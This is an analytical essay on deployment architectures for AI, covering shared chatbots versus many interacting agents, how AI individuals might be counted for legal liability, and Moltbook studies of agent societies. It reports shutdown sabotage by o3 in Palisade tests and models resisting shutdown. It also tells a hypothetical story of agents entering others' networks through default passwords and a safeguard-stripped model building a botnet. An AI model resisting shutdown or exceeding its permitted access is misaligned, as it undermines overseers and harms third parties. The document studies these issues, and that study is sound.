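# One shared AI system or many machine agents: how the form of deployment changes risk and governance

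## The question and its terms

Companies and governments can deploy artificial intelligence in two broad ways. In the first, most people consult the same system. In the second, people and organisations each have their own AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, and these agents deal with one another as well as with humans. The two differ in their deployment architecture, meaning how many models, copies, data stores and operators there are and how they connect. This architecture affects how far a mistake spreads, who can read private records, who can switch the system off and whose interests it serves.

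Suppose a woman's left hand has been numb for three days. In the first arrangement, she describes the numbness to a chatbot that a billion other people use, and it tells her how serious this might be and which kind of doctor to see. In the second, she tells her personal agent. It asks an agent at her clinic which appointments are free and what the triage rules are for numbness, asks an agent at her insurer whether her policy covers a nerve test, and books an appointment. The medical advice could be identical. But if the chatbot underestimates how serious a numb hand could be, it does so for everyone who asks. In the second arrangement, if the insurer has set its agent to hold down spending, her own agent has to detect that and contest it.

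### One chatbot, many conversations

A chatbot is built on a trained AI program called a model. The model is defined by its weights, the numbers set during training, and a large model has many billions of them. When training ends, the company copies the weights onto machines in many data centres. Because the copies are identical, they respond to the same text in much the same way, apart from some randomness the company leaves in the choice of words.

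When the woman sends her message, dispatching software passes it to whichever machine has room. Her second message may go to a different machine, but she will not notice, because the weights do not change as she types. The software sends the conversation so far with each new message, and the model works from that text. Machines store intermediate results to avoid repeating work, but this does not change the method. One machine also handles many strangers' conversations at the same time, and the computation for one does not draw on the text of another. An instance is one running copy of a model with its own conversation or task, so it corresponds more closely to a session than to a machine.

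Memory works the same way. Suppose she mentions her diabetes in January and the chatbot takes it into account in a reply in March. The weights have not changed since January. The company's software saved a note under her account and now adds it to the text the model receives. Another customer's session does not get that note, even if it runs a second later on the same machine.

This separation comes from software rather than hardware, and it is older than chatbots. *The Computer Utility and the Community* (Fano, 1967) described a system at MIT on which about thirty people at a time used a single IBM computer, each with the illusion of having a private one. A password protected each person's files, and a "permit" command could open a file to named colleagues, to everybody, or to everybody except a named person. Privacy on a chatbot is still a setting that software enforces. The operator, the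 company or public body that runs a system and can change it or switch it off, could pool the notes of all its users. It could also train its next model on their conversations, which would put something from millions of separate sessions into weights that everyone shares. Fano already saw a reason to pool information, since he thought that how much a computer system could help any one person depended largely on how much information it had about the activities of others.

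An agent is one or more instances that have tools, memory and a goal and can act over many steps. The model writes a request, for example to look up a calendar. The surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model uses that result to write the next request. This repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. Agents from different makers need common formats for such requests. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, lists two of these standards, the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol, among the things a large network of agents would depend on.

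In an example from the same paper, a coordinating agent has to produce a financial report. It sends a second agent to find market news and company filings, a third to extract revenue and income from the filings, and a fourth to run the trend analysis, and then the coordinating agent writes the summary. If one bank ordered the report, all four agents have the same principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The case of the numb hand involved only three agents but also three principals, since the patient, the clinic and the insurer want different things. The number of separate interests therefore cannot be inferred from the number of agents. An agent's principal may also differ from its operator, as when one software company runs both the insurer's agent and the patient's.

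### Four respects in which a system can be "one"

From here on, a shared system means an AI that most people use and that is shared in at least one of four ways. Its users may share its weights, so the same trained numbers produce everyone's answers. They may share a data store, so one system can read everyone's records. They may share an operator, or the system's copies may all pursue the same goals.

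Any one of these four can be common without the other three. Each of the first four rows below is a simplified example, and the last row is the familiar chatbot.

| Arrangement | Weights | Data store | Operator | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand hospitals download the same model and run it on their own records, for their own purposes | One | Many | Many | Many |
| Rival companies' models all read one national store of health records | Many | One | Many | Many |
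| One company runs a different model for each client and keeps the clients' records apart | Many | Many | One | Many |
| Independently built agents all come to hold the same values | Many | Many | Many | One |
| A large public chatbot today | One | Many | One | Partly one |

Each of today's large chatbots has one operator and shares weights across users, but keeps their sessions separate. "One set of weights" is an approximation, because a company usually offers several models of different sizes and replaces them often. Several companies run such chatbots, so the world has a handful of these systems.

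Goals are "partly one" because the company trains the same general conduct into every copy, such as a refusal to help build weapons, but each instance takes its task from the person using it. If a landlord and a tenant both ask the same chatbot to draft letters in their dispute, two instances of one model will argue opposite sides. Goals are also the hardest of the four to check. Engineers with access can compare two sets of weights number by number, a data store has an owner and a location, and an operator has a legal name. But an outsider has to infer goals from behaviour, and finding that two agents run on the same weights does not settle whether they share goals. Whether such copies are one individual is a separate question about identity.

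The distinction matters because different risks depend on different features of a deployment. A blind spot in a model's weights is present in every copy, whoever runs it. The most a leak can expose is everything in the data store. A government or owner that wants to redirect a system to its own purposes needs power over the operator. Agents can come into conflict wherever their goals differ, even if they are otherwise identical.

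So a change in one column need not bring the benefits that depend on another. The woman's agent, the clinic's and the insurer's might all rent the same model from the same company. The three agents would serve different principals but might make the same mistake about numb hands. If the clinic's agent agreed with hers, she might take that as a second opinion, although it would be closer to a repeat of the first. Conversely, a single chatbot could serve a billion people without pooling their medical records. Arguments about "one AI" and "many AIs" often switch between these senses, and much of the apparent disagreement disappears once each side specifies which column it means.

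### Earlier versions of the question

The question predates AI. In *World Brain*, the novelist H. G. Wells (1938) proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia, run by an organisation that would collect, sort and summarise everything known. It would "centralise mentally but perhaps not physically", since microfilm made it possible to keep exact copies in Peru, China, Iceland and Central Africa in case of destruction. Wells dreaded "an improvised knowledge dictatorship", but he deliberately left the organisation's constitution vague and did not specify who would prevent such a dictatorship.

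By the 1960s engineers expected people to buy computing from a utility, as they bought electricity. In *The Computers of Tomorrow*, Greenberger (1964) asked whether there would be one integrated supplier, like the telephone company AT&T, or many, like the local power and gas companies. He thought the cost of writing the enormous programs might favour a regulated monopoly, and that if the industry stayed private, one or two giant firms would probably dominate it. Three years later, Fano predicted that the next generation would find it naive to ask whether computers lead to more or less centralisation, because the terms would no longer be relevant, but they still are.

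In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine.

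A singleton is different from a widely used AI, though people often confuse the two. A chatbot that everyone consults is not a singleton because it has neither of those powers, since a court can fine its operator and a rival can take its customers. A singleton also doesn't have to be one program. Bostrom says it "need not be monolithic" and could contain many kinds of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. He allows that one could form without a central authority, if all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to accept the same fundamental values. That is close to the fourth row of the table, on the scale of a civilisation.

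In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) argued against picturing advanced AI as a single mind with a single aim. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, general ability belongs to a growing range of services, each limited to a task such as translation or engineering design, and one of them develops new services. Agents are one kind of product among others. But Drexler also saw a decisive advantage in some centralization. Developers could gather information from many deployed systems, so that the makers of self-driving cars, for instance, could draw on millions of miles of driving a day.

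Later developments fit his model only in part. People do use AI as a set of services, but a single general model now often translates, summarises and programs, where one might have expected a specialised system for each task. In the table's terms, many services share one set of weights.

### The question now

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), Singer and Garzino Demo, two philosophers at the University of Pennsylvania, think the field has settled on "one" without much argument. They observe that developers compete to build the single strongest model, that benchmarks score models one at a time, and that millions of people consult individual models every day. They would prefer teams of agents that approach a problem in different ways. One of their examples is research on peptic ulcers. Early evidence favoured stomach acid as the cause, and research on bacteria nearly disappeared.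 The bacterial explanation, which was correct, survived because a few dissenters kept working on it.

Tomašev and colleagues also expect many agents, but for another reason. They take seriously the possibility that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any task that people routinely do, will first appear as a "patchwork" of agents. No single agent would be general, but each would pass work to whichever had the right skill or tool. They say this describes a future network, not the present one. Its general ability would be hard to anticipate, because developers test systems individually and no individual system would have it.

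Both papers favor many agents, but they disagree about the value of shared weights. Tomašev and colleagues count it as an advantage that digital agents may be copies of one base model, because this reduces misalignment within the group. Singer and Garzino Demo hold that a team's value lies in its members' differences, and that a team of near-identical copies would lose most of it. Both points have merit, and which matters more probably depends on the task. Agents carrying out a settled plan benefit from being alike, while a group searching for the unknown cause of a disease needs members that do not all give up on the same hypothesis.

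One case fits the table badly. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, starts from Wells and argues that separate proprietary AI services, together with the people and devices connected to them, may join into one or more "global brain" networks that process information and develop goals as a whole. Nobody would have designed such a network, no single company would operate it, and its weights and data stores could all be separate. If it were unified in any of the four respects, it would be in its goals, which no principal would have given it.

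This is the most speculative of the positions described here. Schneider thinks such a network is likely within five to ten years if current trends continue, but grants that it is hard to tell whether one already exists, because it could have hidden capacities. An outside observer who saw many services behaving in a coordinated way would also have to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as common training data or companies copying one another.

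## How to tell whether AI copies are one system or several

People count one another by their bodies, but AI programs have none, and an operator can copy or delete a program in seconds. Anyone counting them has to choose whether to go by their weights, their memory, their goals, the principal they work for or the action they take together. The question here is how many actors took part in a single event, which is narrower than what a billion users of a chatbot have in common.

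### Five tests and where they fail

Weights are the easiest to check, but copies with identical weights can work against each other, as the landlord's and the tenant's letter-writers did. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine two copies of Anthropic's model Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to book it to Copenhagen. Anyone who counts the copies as one system will miss the conflict. The weights test can also divide what users see as one system, because some chatbots send easy questions to one model and hard ones to another within the same conversation.

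Counting systems by memory separates the two travel agents, because each has its own record of what it has been told. This method works less well with branching, where an operator duplicates a long conversation and lets both copies continue. The copies share a past, so a test based on that past counts them as one system, even though each can now act without the other having a record of it.

Two instances might instead count as one agent if they work towards the same goals. But goals with the same wording can set agents against each other. Philosophers call a goal indexical if it is achieved only when the agent achieves it personally. A woman who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when her friend climbs it. Two sales agents that each aim to "close this deal myself" have the same goal word for word, but only one can succeed. To apply the test properly, an investigator would have to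 know whether a goal is indexical, and a model's behaviour may not reveal this.

The fourth test counts instances as one system if they work for the same principal, regardless of how they are built or run. If a firm has one agent keep its accounts and another audit them, this test counts the two as one system, even though the firm especially needs to keep them separate.

If coordinated action is the test, different models that work as a team rightly count as one system. But so do a buyer's agent and a seller's agent, because they have to exchange messages, agree on a price and arrange delivery, even though each is trying to get the better deal.

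### Seventeen copies and a crime

Arbel and colleagues open with a story set in 2030. A user's AI assistant, Claude 6.1-Agent, offers to speed up a slow home internet connection, and the user agrees. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network, and others consult a service that runs on GPT-7, another company's model. Small, cheap Qwen agents examine the router and look for nearby access points, and Alexa, which manages the home's devices, coordinates with the group. Twenty minutes later, Alexa reports that the connection can improve by 60%.

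Three months later, two FBI agents knock on the door. The home network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's, because one or more of the AI agents found weak points and entered default passwords. Under US law that is a felony. The logs show that an agent labelled "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" authorised one of the routes, but nobody claims that agent. The Qwen agents, which no longer exist, had exchanged data with MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced network-mapping service. MeshBoost maintains that its agents only relay what users provide.

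The story has several possible explanations. In one, a wrongdoer had stripped the safeguards from an instance of GPT-7 and told it to build a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, by way of home-optimisation services. It started fifteen Qwen agents to help, and they led an innocent Claude into a trap. For that version, and on the assumption that MeshBoost's agents had no aim of their own, the five tests give these counts:

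| Test | Number of actors | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated action | One | Everything that contributed to the unlawful connection |
| Same goals | Two | The agents working for a faster connection, and those building the botnet |
| Same principal | Three | The agents of the householder, of MeshBoost and of the wrongdoer |
| Same weights | Three to five | Claude, GPT-7 and Qwen, plus whatever models run Alexa and MeshBoost |
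| Same memory | At least 36 | Eighteen Claudes, fifteen Qwens, and at least one instance each of GPT-7, Alexa and MeshBoost |

The first row groups the innocent Claude with the agents that deceived it. The last row classes the eighteen Claudes as unrelated, although they started as exact copies with the same job.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues divide the legal problem in two. Thin identity links each AI action to the human principal behind it. Thick identity picks out the AI agent that acted, meaning a lasting unit with coherent goals, however many instances it contains.

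Banks already do something like thin identification when they verify who owns an account. This is harder with AI agents, because everyone who runs them risks liability and so has a reason to make them hard to trace. Starting another instance is also far easier than stealing a person's identity. In the story, the unclaimed build could have been working for the householder or for MeshBoost, or someone could have started it just for the break-in.

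Few people would dispute that the law needs thin identity. The argument that it also needs thick identity has three premises:

1. Liability for humans will leave many harms undeterred.
2. AI agents change their behaviour when the law changes what that behaviour costs them.
3. A penalty works only if it sets back the goals of the agent that did the harm.

If all three hold, the law has to tell AI agents apart by their goals.

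In support of the first, Arbel and colleagues point out that a principal may be abroad, dead, bankrupt or impossible to find. They also think liability fails when the principal is easy to find and careful, because even a careful principal may not know what an agent will decide, and checking every decision would cost more than the agent saves. They compare this with a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree. Sometimes the company should pay, but no legal system would hold only the company liable, because the employee knows his own plans and can prevent the killings by not committing them.

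The third premise rests on a story about identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either of them misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If instead both twins are content as long as either one gets what she wants, Anna will confess to whatever Betty did and might sign her property over to Betty before a court can seize it, so the law has to punish both. The law should count two agents in the first case and one in the second, although the twins' bodies are the same in both. This seems right for anything that responds to penalties at all, so most of the argument depends on whether AI agents do.

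Arbel and colleagues argue that AI agents will necessarily respond to legal penalties, because companies build agents to pursue goals around obstacles, and a penalty is another obstacle. An agent only has to learn about the penalty while it works and have a goal that the penalty would obstruct; it need not feel fear. They built an online simulation in which readers can change the legal consequences and watch real models adjust. They also cite tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the instructions said that the computer held the only copy of the model.

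These results suggest that a model's behaviour depends on the consequences it reads about. But o3 also resisted less when the researchers replaced "allow yourself to be shut down" with "allow the machine to be shut down", which describes the same event. A penalty whose effect depends that much on its wording would be an unreliable deterrent. In a simulation, the model also reads what the penalty is, whereas an agent at work would have to know the law and estimate its chance of being caught.

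A court also cannot punish Qwen agents that ceased to exist months before the FBI arrived. Deterrence could still work if their goal outlasted them, since an agent whose goal is a fast home connection has reason to avoid anything that would get the connection cut off. An agent that aims only to finish its task in twenty minutes has nothing for a court to take away. So the premise is plausible for long-running agents that control money or accounts, and weak for disposable helpers. *How to Count AIs* proposes companies that AIs run and whose assets a court could seize, which would put more agents in the first group.

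The legal scholar Jack Balkin took the opposing view in a 2015 article that Arbel and colleagues quote. He wrote that the law does not treat AI agents as having rights or responsibilities, so its key question is "how to allocate rights and duties among human beings". Ian Ayres and Balkin called AI systems "risky agents without intentions" in the title of a 2024 article. If only human duties matter, thin identity is enough, and nobody needs to know whether the Claudes were one agent or eighteen.

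A defender of this view has a good reply to the Wal-Mart example, which is that the law could make principals pay for any harm their agents cause, however careful the principals were. People would then keep agents out of risky settings, pay for better monitoring or buy insurance. Arbel and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they hold that liability deters nothing where the principal could not practicably have prevented the harm, because the principal could have chosen not to use the agent. Their argument is stronger for principals who are bankrupt or beyond the law's reach. In those cases, liability for humans works only if the law can hold someone else liable, such as the developer.

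### What a user is talking to

Philosophers have approached the same problem by asking what a chatbot's user is talking to. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2025) argues that it is at least a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, meaning that people can interpret its behaviour as if it had a mind, whether or not it really does. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, summarise his criteria for what the user is talking to: it should process the messages and produce the replies, last through the conversation, be a single unified system, and have coherent beliefs and desires that match the ones it appears to have.

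By these criteria, the model is a poor candidate. It is an abstract mathematical function that does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently with different users that no single set of beliefs fits it. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a conversation can move between machines and several conversations can run on the same machine. The remaining candidate is the virtual instance, which is the model running one conversation on whatever hardware. But if the company switches models halfway through the conversation, there are two virtual instances. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, a chain of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before.

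An AI spread over many machines may still be a single thing. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?*, a forum post, relays Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which also exists on hardware around the world but which shoppers treat as one cart.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks chatbot users are under an illusion if they believe they are talking to one lasting partner. Ten exchanges in a conversation might involve ten data centres, connected only by a transcript. He compares the user to a patient who sees a different doctor at every appointment. He thinks no patient would accept one doctor's promise that passing on full transcripts will in effect give them the same doctor every time.

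In *What's it like to be a chat?*, Keeling and Street (2026) reply that two doctors differ in training and temperament, whereas two instances of one model are exact duplicates. If the second doctor had the same memories and dispositions as the first, the patient's objection would no longer be convincing. They concede that this reply does not help when a company switches between different models. For that case, they propose that the user and the model create the chatbot's character together, much as players of Dungeons & Dragons create theirs. The character then exists in the exchange between them and can survive a change of model. This preserves a single conversation partner, but it makes the user part of that partner.

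Beckmann and Butlin instead answer Birch by describing how a model works. As a model processes each token, a word or piece of a word, it stores numerical summaries that it uses when producing later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model from Meta, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier text (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 earlier positions), and each link carries 128 numbers. They conclude that far more than a transcript connects the steps. This may not refute Birch, since a fresh machine with the same weights can recompute all those numbers from the transcript. But if they are right, their argument counts against threads, because the links do not carry over to a different model, so a conversation that switches models has two partners rather than the one Chalmers counts.

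Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously two ways of counting individuals by persona, the character a model adopts. Researchers have found directions in a model's internal activity that track traits such as sycophancy, and can strengthen or weaken a trait by pushing the activity along its direction. An individual might therefore be a stretch of one conversation in which the model keeps to a single persona. Or it might be all the stretches with that persona, across every conversation with the same model. In that case, millions of people who meet a chatbot's default persona could be talking to the same individual. The evidence that models have such clearly bounded personas is still preliminary.

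Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, criticises Chalmers for concentrating on the mechanics of chatbots and neglecting what talking to one is like. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, starts from that experience, with users who recognise a reply as "so Claude" before they have any theory of what Claude is. Nobody has yet properly tested whether these users are recognising a real character. Even if they are, they can't use it to work out how many individuals there are, because another model or a human parodist can reproduce the character, and the character can disappear during a conversation that continues on the same model. These cases are a strong objection to counting individuals by persona alone.

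Character may still be what users care about. When OpenAI tried to retire its model GPT-4o, many users objected to losing its warmth, and the company restored access. Loi thinks such users could suffer a real loss even if no individual had ceased to exist.

### Agents made of separate parts

An agent needs goals, knowledge of its situation, the ability to plan and the means to act. A person has all of these together, but human institutions sometimes divide them. The executor of a will, for instance, plans and acts to achieve someone else's goals. With AI the division can go further, because a developer can keep the goal in a text file, rent the planning from one company and connect it to another company's tools.

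In the internet story, the householder supplied the goal. The Qwen agents and MeshBoost supplied information about nearby networks, the Claudes and GPT-7 worked out the plan, and whichever agent could change the router's settings carried it out. If nobody was malicious, the cause could have been a false report from MeshBoost that the contractor's network was open to the public. The agent that authorised the route would then have acted sensibly on bad information. A court might not find a single agent responsible, because the goal, the error and the act would each have come from a different party.

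### What depends on the count

Beckmann and Butlin allow that there may be no single correct answer, and the practical uses of a count support this, since different uses need different counts. To compensate a victim, a court needs to find the principals, of whom there were three in the version with the botnet. To deter agents directly, it would need to group them by goals. Existing law does not settle which count to use. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk that a model will evade its developer's or user's control. But as Arbel and colleagues note, it does not specify how to attribute an evasion when the same weights run in millions of instances.

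Whether a safety measure works can also depend on whether copies count as one system or several. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models, partly because some models act to avoid being shut down. The promise might make an agent less likely to resist shutdown if its goals concern the model as a whole, but not if they concern only the task in one conversation, since preserving the weights doesn't help complete that task.

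Counting instances would be useless for votes and quotas. Suppose a concert hall limits each buyer to four tickets. If it applied the limit to each instance, the householder's eighteen Claudes could buy 72. A limit per model would be too strict, since thousands of unconnected customers might use the same one. The hall has to count principals, which requires thin identity, and an online poll open to AI agents would have to do the same. The exception would be a vote or a protection that AIs held for their own sake. Anyone who proposed one would have to settle which unit has interests, and so whether to count threads, virtual instances or personas.

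Judging whether a check is independent requires yet another way of counting systems. If the householder had asked a fresh instance of Claude to review the proposed route, its approval would have been worth as little as the clinic agent's second opinion on the numb hand, because the weights were the same. GPT-7 has different weights, but it could have repeated MeshBoost's error if it had worked from MeshBoost's map. Different weights and better data would not have helped if the reviewer had been the instance the wrongdoer controlled, because that instance was working for the wrongdoer rather than the householder.

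## Whether machine agents could form a social class

Deploying many agents works only if they remain separate. A patient's agent is useful because it will argue with the insurer's. If agents developed common interests and acted on them together, the patient could no longer count on their agent to do this, and people would be dealing with something like a new social class. Sociologists disagree about what a class is, but their definitions give some idea of what to look for.

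### What makes a class

In 1847, Karl Marx described how industry had turned the mass of the population into workers. In his account, people belong to a class because of their position in production. Factory owners hold the machines and materials, while workers have only their labour to sell. That shared position gives workers common interests, such as higher wages, even if they never act on them. Marx thought such a group was already a class in relation to the owners, but became a class "for itself" only when its members united in a struggle. He noted that English workers gave up a good part of their wages to support their unions, which amazed economists who thought unions existed only to raise wages.

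Rivals can still form a class in this sense. Marx observed that factory owners share interests against the workers even though they have opposed interests as competitors.

In the early twentieth century, Max Weber distinguished classes, status groups and parties, which Marx had joined. For Weber, a class is a set of people whose chances in life depend in a similar way on what they own or can sell on a market. They need not know one another. Weber's *Social Stratification and Class Structure* says that organisations may develop from shared class interests but need not. A status group is a set of people who receive a similar degree of social honour, and it usually forms a community. A party is an organisation that people form to achieve an end. Erik Olin Wright (2002) explains that the three differ in their sphere (economic, communal or political) and in how far each implies a shared identity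 and collective action. A class implies neither, whereas a party implies both.

These definitions suggest four tests for agents.

| Test | Among human workers | What would count among agents |
|---|---|---|
| Shared position | They sell their labour to people who own the factory | They work on terms that someone else sets |
| Shared interests | Higher wages | An outcome that benefits agents whoever their principals are |
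| Lasting norms | Refusing to cross a picket line | Rules that agents enforce on one another and that outlast individual members |
| Collective action | A strike | Acting together for the group at a cost to their own tasks |

A group can pass only some of these tests. If its members share norms but not an economic position, that would suggest a status group. If they take organised action but share neither, that would suggest a party.

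### Position and interests

Most agents share a position, in that someone else owns their weights, the computers they run on and whatever they produce. The operator decides how long each agent runs and how much computing it may use, and can delete it at any time. If class depends on control over the work, as it did for Marx, agents easily meet that criterion.

Machine agents do not meet Weber's definition of a class, because the money for an agent's work goes to its principal or operator. Weber did not count even slaves as a class, since they could not use goods or services on a market for their own benefit. He called them a status group.

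Shared interests are harder to find. Agents get most of their goals from their principals, and principals want different things. Agents are most likely to share an interest in things that almost any goal requires, such as computing power or not being shut down, and some models have sabotaged their own shutdown in tests. But an agent that wants to keep running has no obvious reason to want other agents to keep running. A buyer's agent gains nothing if the seller's agent survives, and the two may compete for the same computing power. For agents, the equivalent of a general rise in wages, which helps every worker, might be a law against deleting them, but there is no good evidence that agents with different principals work towards anything like that.

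Most of the evidence concerns norms and collective action, and much of it comes from one website.

### A social network for agents

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site modelled on Reddit where only AI agents were supposed to post. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers. They write posts, comment, vote and join communities called submolts. Within days they had produced manifestos, debates about consciousness and a lobster-themed religion, Crustafarianism. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity."

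*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine days of activity, in which 27,269 agents wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments in 3,790 communities. Keyword searches found about 100,000 mentions each of governance and economic life, as well as mentions of cooperation, conflict and religion, though one religion, Crustafarianism, had only 51 subscribers. The paper describes this as an emergent society. However, keyword counts measure vocabulary, so many posts about government don't show that the agents had formed one.

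The agents had little back-and-forth, however. Zhang and colleagues found 148,273 pairs of agents in which at least one had replied to the other, but both had replied in only 4.1% of those pairs. Most comments (88.8%) answered the original post rather than another comment, and no thread went deeper than four levels. Nearly half of the communities (47.3%) became inactive within an hour of their creation.

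Longer studies found much the same. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) followed the site for 40 days and measured reciprocity at 3.3%. It cites figures from 22% to 60% for human platforms, although the 22% figure measures mutual following on Twitter rather than replies. It also found that 91.4% of agents that started a thread never returned to it.

Much of the apparent social order came from Moltbook's operator. A file from the site tells each agent to fetch a checklist from its server every 30 minutes and work through it. The agent reads the feed, may comment or post, and then stops. Agents that follow the same checklist will behave alike without having agreed on anything. When Moltbook changed a rule that its software enforced, such as a limit on posting, behaviour changed at once. Agents ignored gentler advice, such as to upvote good posts, until Moltbook made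 it an explicit step in the checklist.

### Whether the agents influenced one another

People who spend time in a group usually pick up some of its habits. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for the same effect among agents on Moltbook, which by then had more than two million registered agents. They converted each post into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for posts with similar meanings. Whenever an agent commented on another agent's post, they compared that post with about twenty posts the agent had written before commenting and about twenty it wrote afterwards. If the exchange had influenced the agent, its later posts should have been closer in meaning to that post than its earlier ones were.

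After agents commented on a post, their own posts did not, on average, become more similar to it. The change centred on zero and was much the same for random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. Votes made no difference either. An agent's next batch of posts was no closer to its popular posts than to its unpopular ones, and shuffling the scores gave almost the same result. The most influential agents changed from day to day. When Li and colleagues posted questions asking who was influential, the replies showed no agreement and often relied on invented references.

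This is fairly strong evidence against influence on what agents write about. It is weaker evidence about norms, because an agent could learn not to post spam without changing its subject.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, reached a more positive conclusion from a month of data on 148,335 agents. They examined 189 communities with at least a hundred posts each and had a language model judge whether groups of similar posts followed a clear convention. In 130 communities, at least one group did. They also studied how agents responded when a token-trading scheme flooded the site with machine-readable posts, which made up 96% of everything published on 9 February. In communities unrelated to trading, they found 886 posts discussing the flood, of which 305 were complaints. Some came from communities that the flood had not reached.

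Feng and colleagues interpret the complaints as agents enforcing norms. That may be right, but a model trained on years of human forum posts has learned from many examples of people objecting to spam, so the agents could have brought the norm with them rather than developed it together. To show the kind of norm a class would need, researchers would have to find a rule that arose or changed on the site and that later arrivals adopted.

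Feng and colleagues also report that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes. This does not necessarily contradict Li and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things, and an agent could post more often without changing what it posts about. Feng and colleagues' result is also hard to interpret. They measured the share of an agent's posts that came after its most upvoted one, so an agent whose most upvoted post came early would score highly whether or not the votes had affected it.

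It is unclear whether these agents could have kept a norm. Zerhoudi and colleagues say the agents had no memory across sessions, while Li and colleagues list memory among the features that set Moltbook apart from earlier experiments. OpenClaw agents can save notes in files, so this may depend on how each owner configured the agent.

The site has also shrunk. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) tracked it until 6 October 2026 and counted 184,909 agents that had ever posted or commented. The number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell by more than 90%. The paper also found some resemblance to human sites. The rate of new comments on a post fell as the post aged, roughly as it does on Twitter, and most discussions with at least 25 comments included replies to replies. But these patterns describe how attention spreads,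 and they could appear without lasting ties between the agents.

### How much of it was human

Moltbook's agents had human owners, some of whom were steering them. Wiz, a security firm, found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. The site's security was so poor that a human could post as any agent. Zhang and colleagues found signs of common ownership, such as numbered names or duplicated text, in 13.7% of the agents they studied. One operation published the same token-trading message 2,411 times under 136 names.

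Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate autonomous agents from steered ones by how regularly they posted. An agent on a timer should post at regular intervals, while one prompted by a person will post irregularly. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's intervals by their average, so a lower score means more regular posting. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and counted as autonomous, 54.8% scored above 1.0 and counted as human-influenced, and the remaining 29.9% were ambiguous. None of the six viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

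The 15.3% probably underestimates autonomy. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and, with no human involved, posts at random one time in four. Its score would be about 0.87, which puts it in the ambiguous group. Such randomness cannot push the score above 1.0 in the long run, so agents in Li's human-influenced group are less likely to be autonomous, although an agent that posts in bursts when it finds an interesting topic could also score that high.

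Human steering matters most when judging the more dramatic evidence about class, because a manifesto against humanity proves little about agents if a person asked for it. The lack of reciprocity is a more reliable finding, since Li also found it among the autonomous agents. But Moltbook gave agents very little reason to cooperate. They had no common task, and an agent lost nothing by ignoring the others.

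### Agreeing on a letter

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes an experiment that gave agents a reason to agree. Each group had 24 agents, all copies of the same language model. In each round, two agents drawn at random each picked a letter from a list of ten. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see only its own last five games. The instructions did not mention a wider group, and agents earned nothing for group-wide agreement.

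The groups still agreed on a letter. With three of the four models, nearly every agent was using the same letter by about the fifteenth round, and groups of 200 also reached agreement. The winning letter varied from run to run, but each model's groups settled on some letters more often than others.

These preferences could appear even in models that showed none when tested alone. In one test, agents running Meta's Llama 3.1 had to choose between Q and M. They had no measurable preference at first, but by the third game they picked M 56.3% of the time. This happened because they responded differently to equivalent failures with the two letters. An agent that had failed twice, first by playing M against Q and then by playing Q against M, chose M next in 84.8% of cases. After the same two failures with the letters swapped, it chose Q in only 45.1%.

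Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the losing letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% figure came from a group of 48, where one such agent was enough.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that any of this was spontaneous. They argue that the simulation's rules favoured words that had already matched, and that the models may have been reproducing published research on such games from their training data. When Barrie and Törnberg described the set-up to fourteen models, most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating the word as the best move after a match.

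Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that the models believed they were facing one opponent. If every pair had stuck to its first successful letter, the group would have split between several letters. They add that some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned an established letter for a stronger one without any stubborn agents, which is hard to explain as memorisation.

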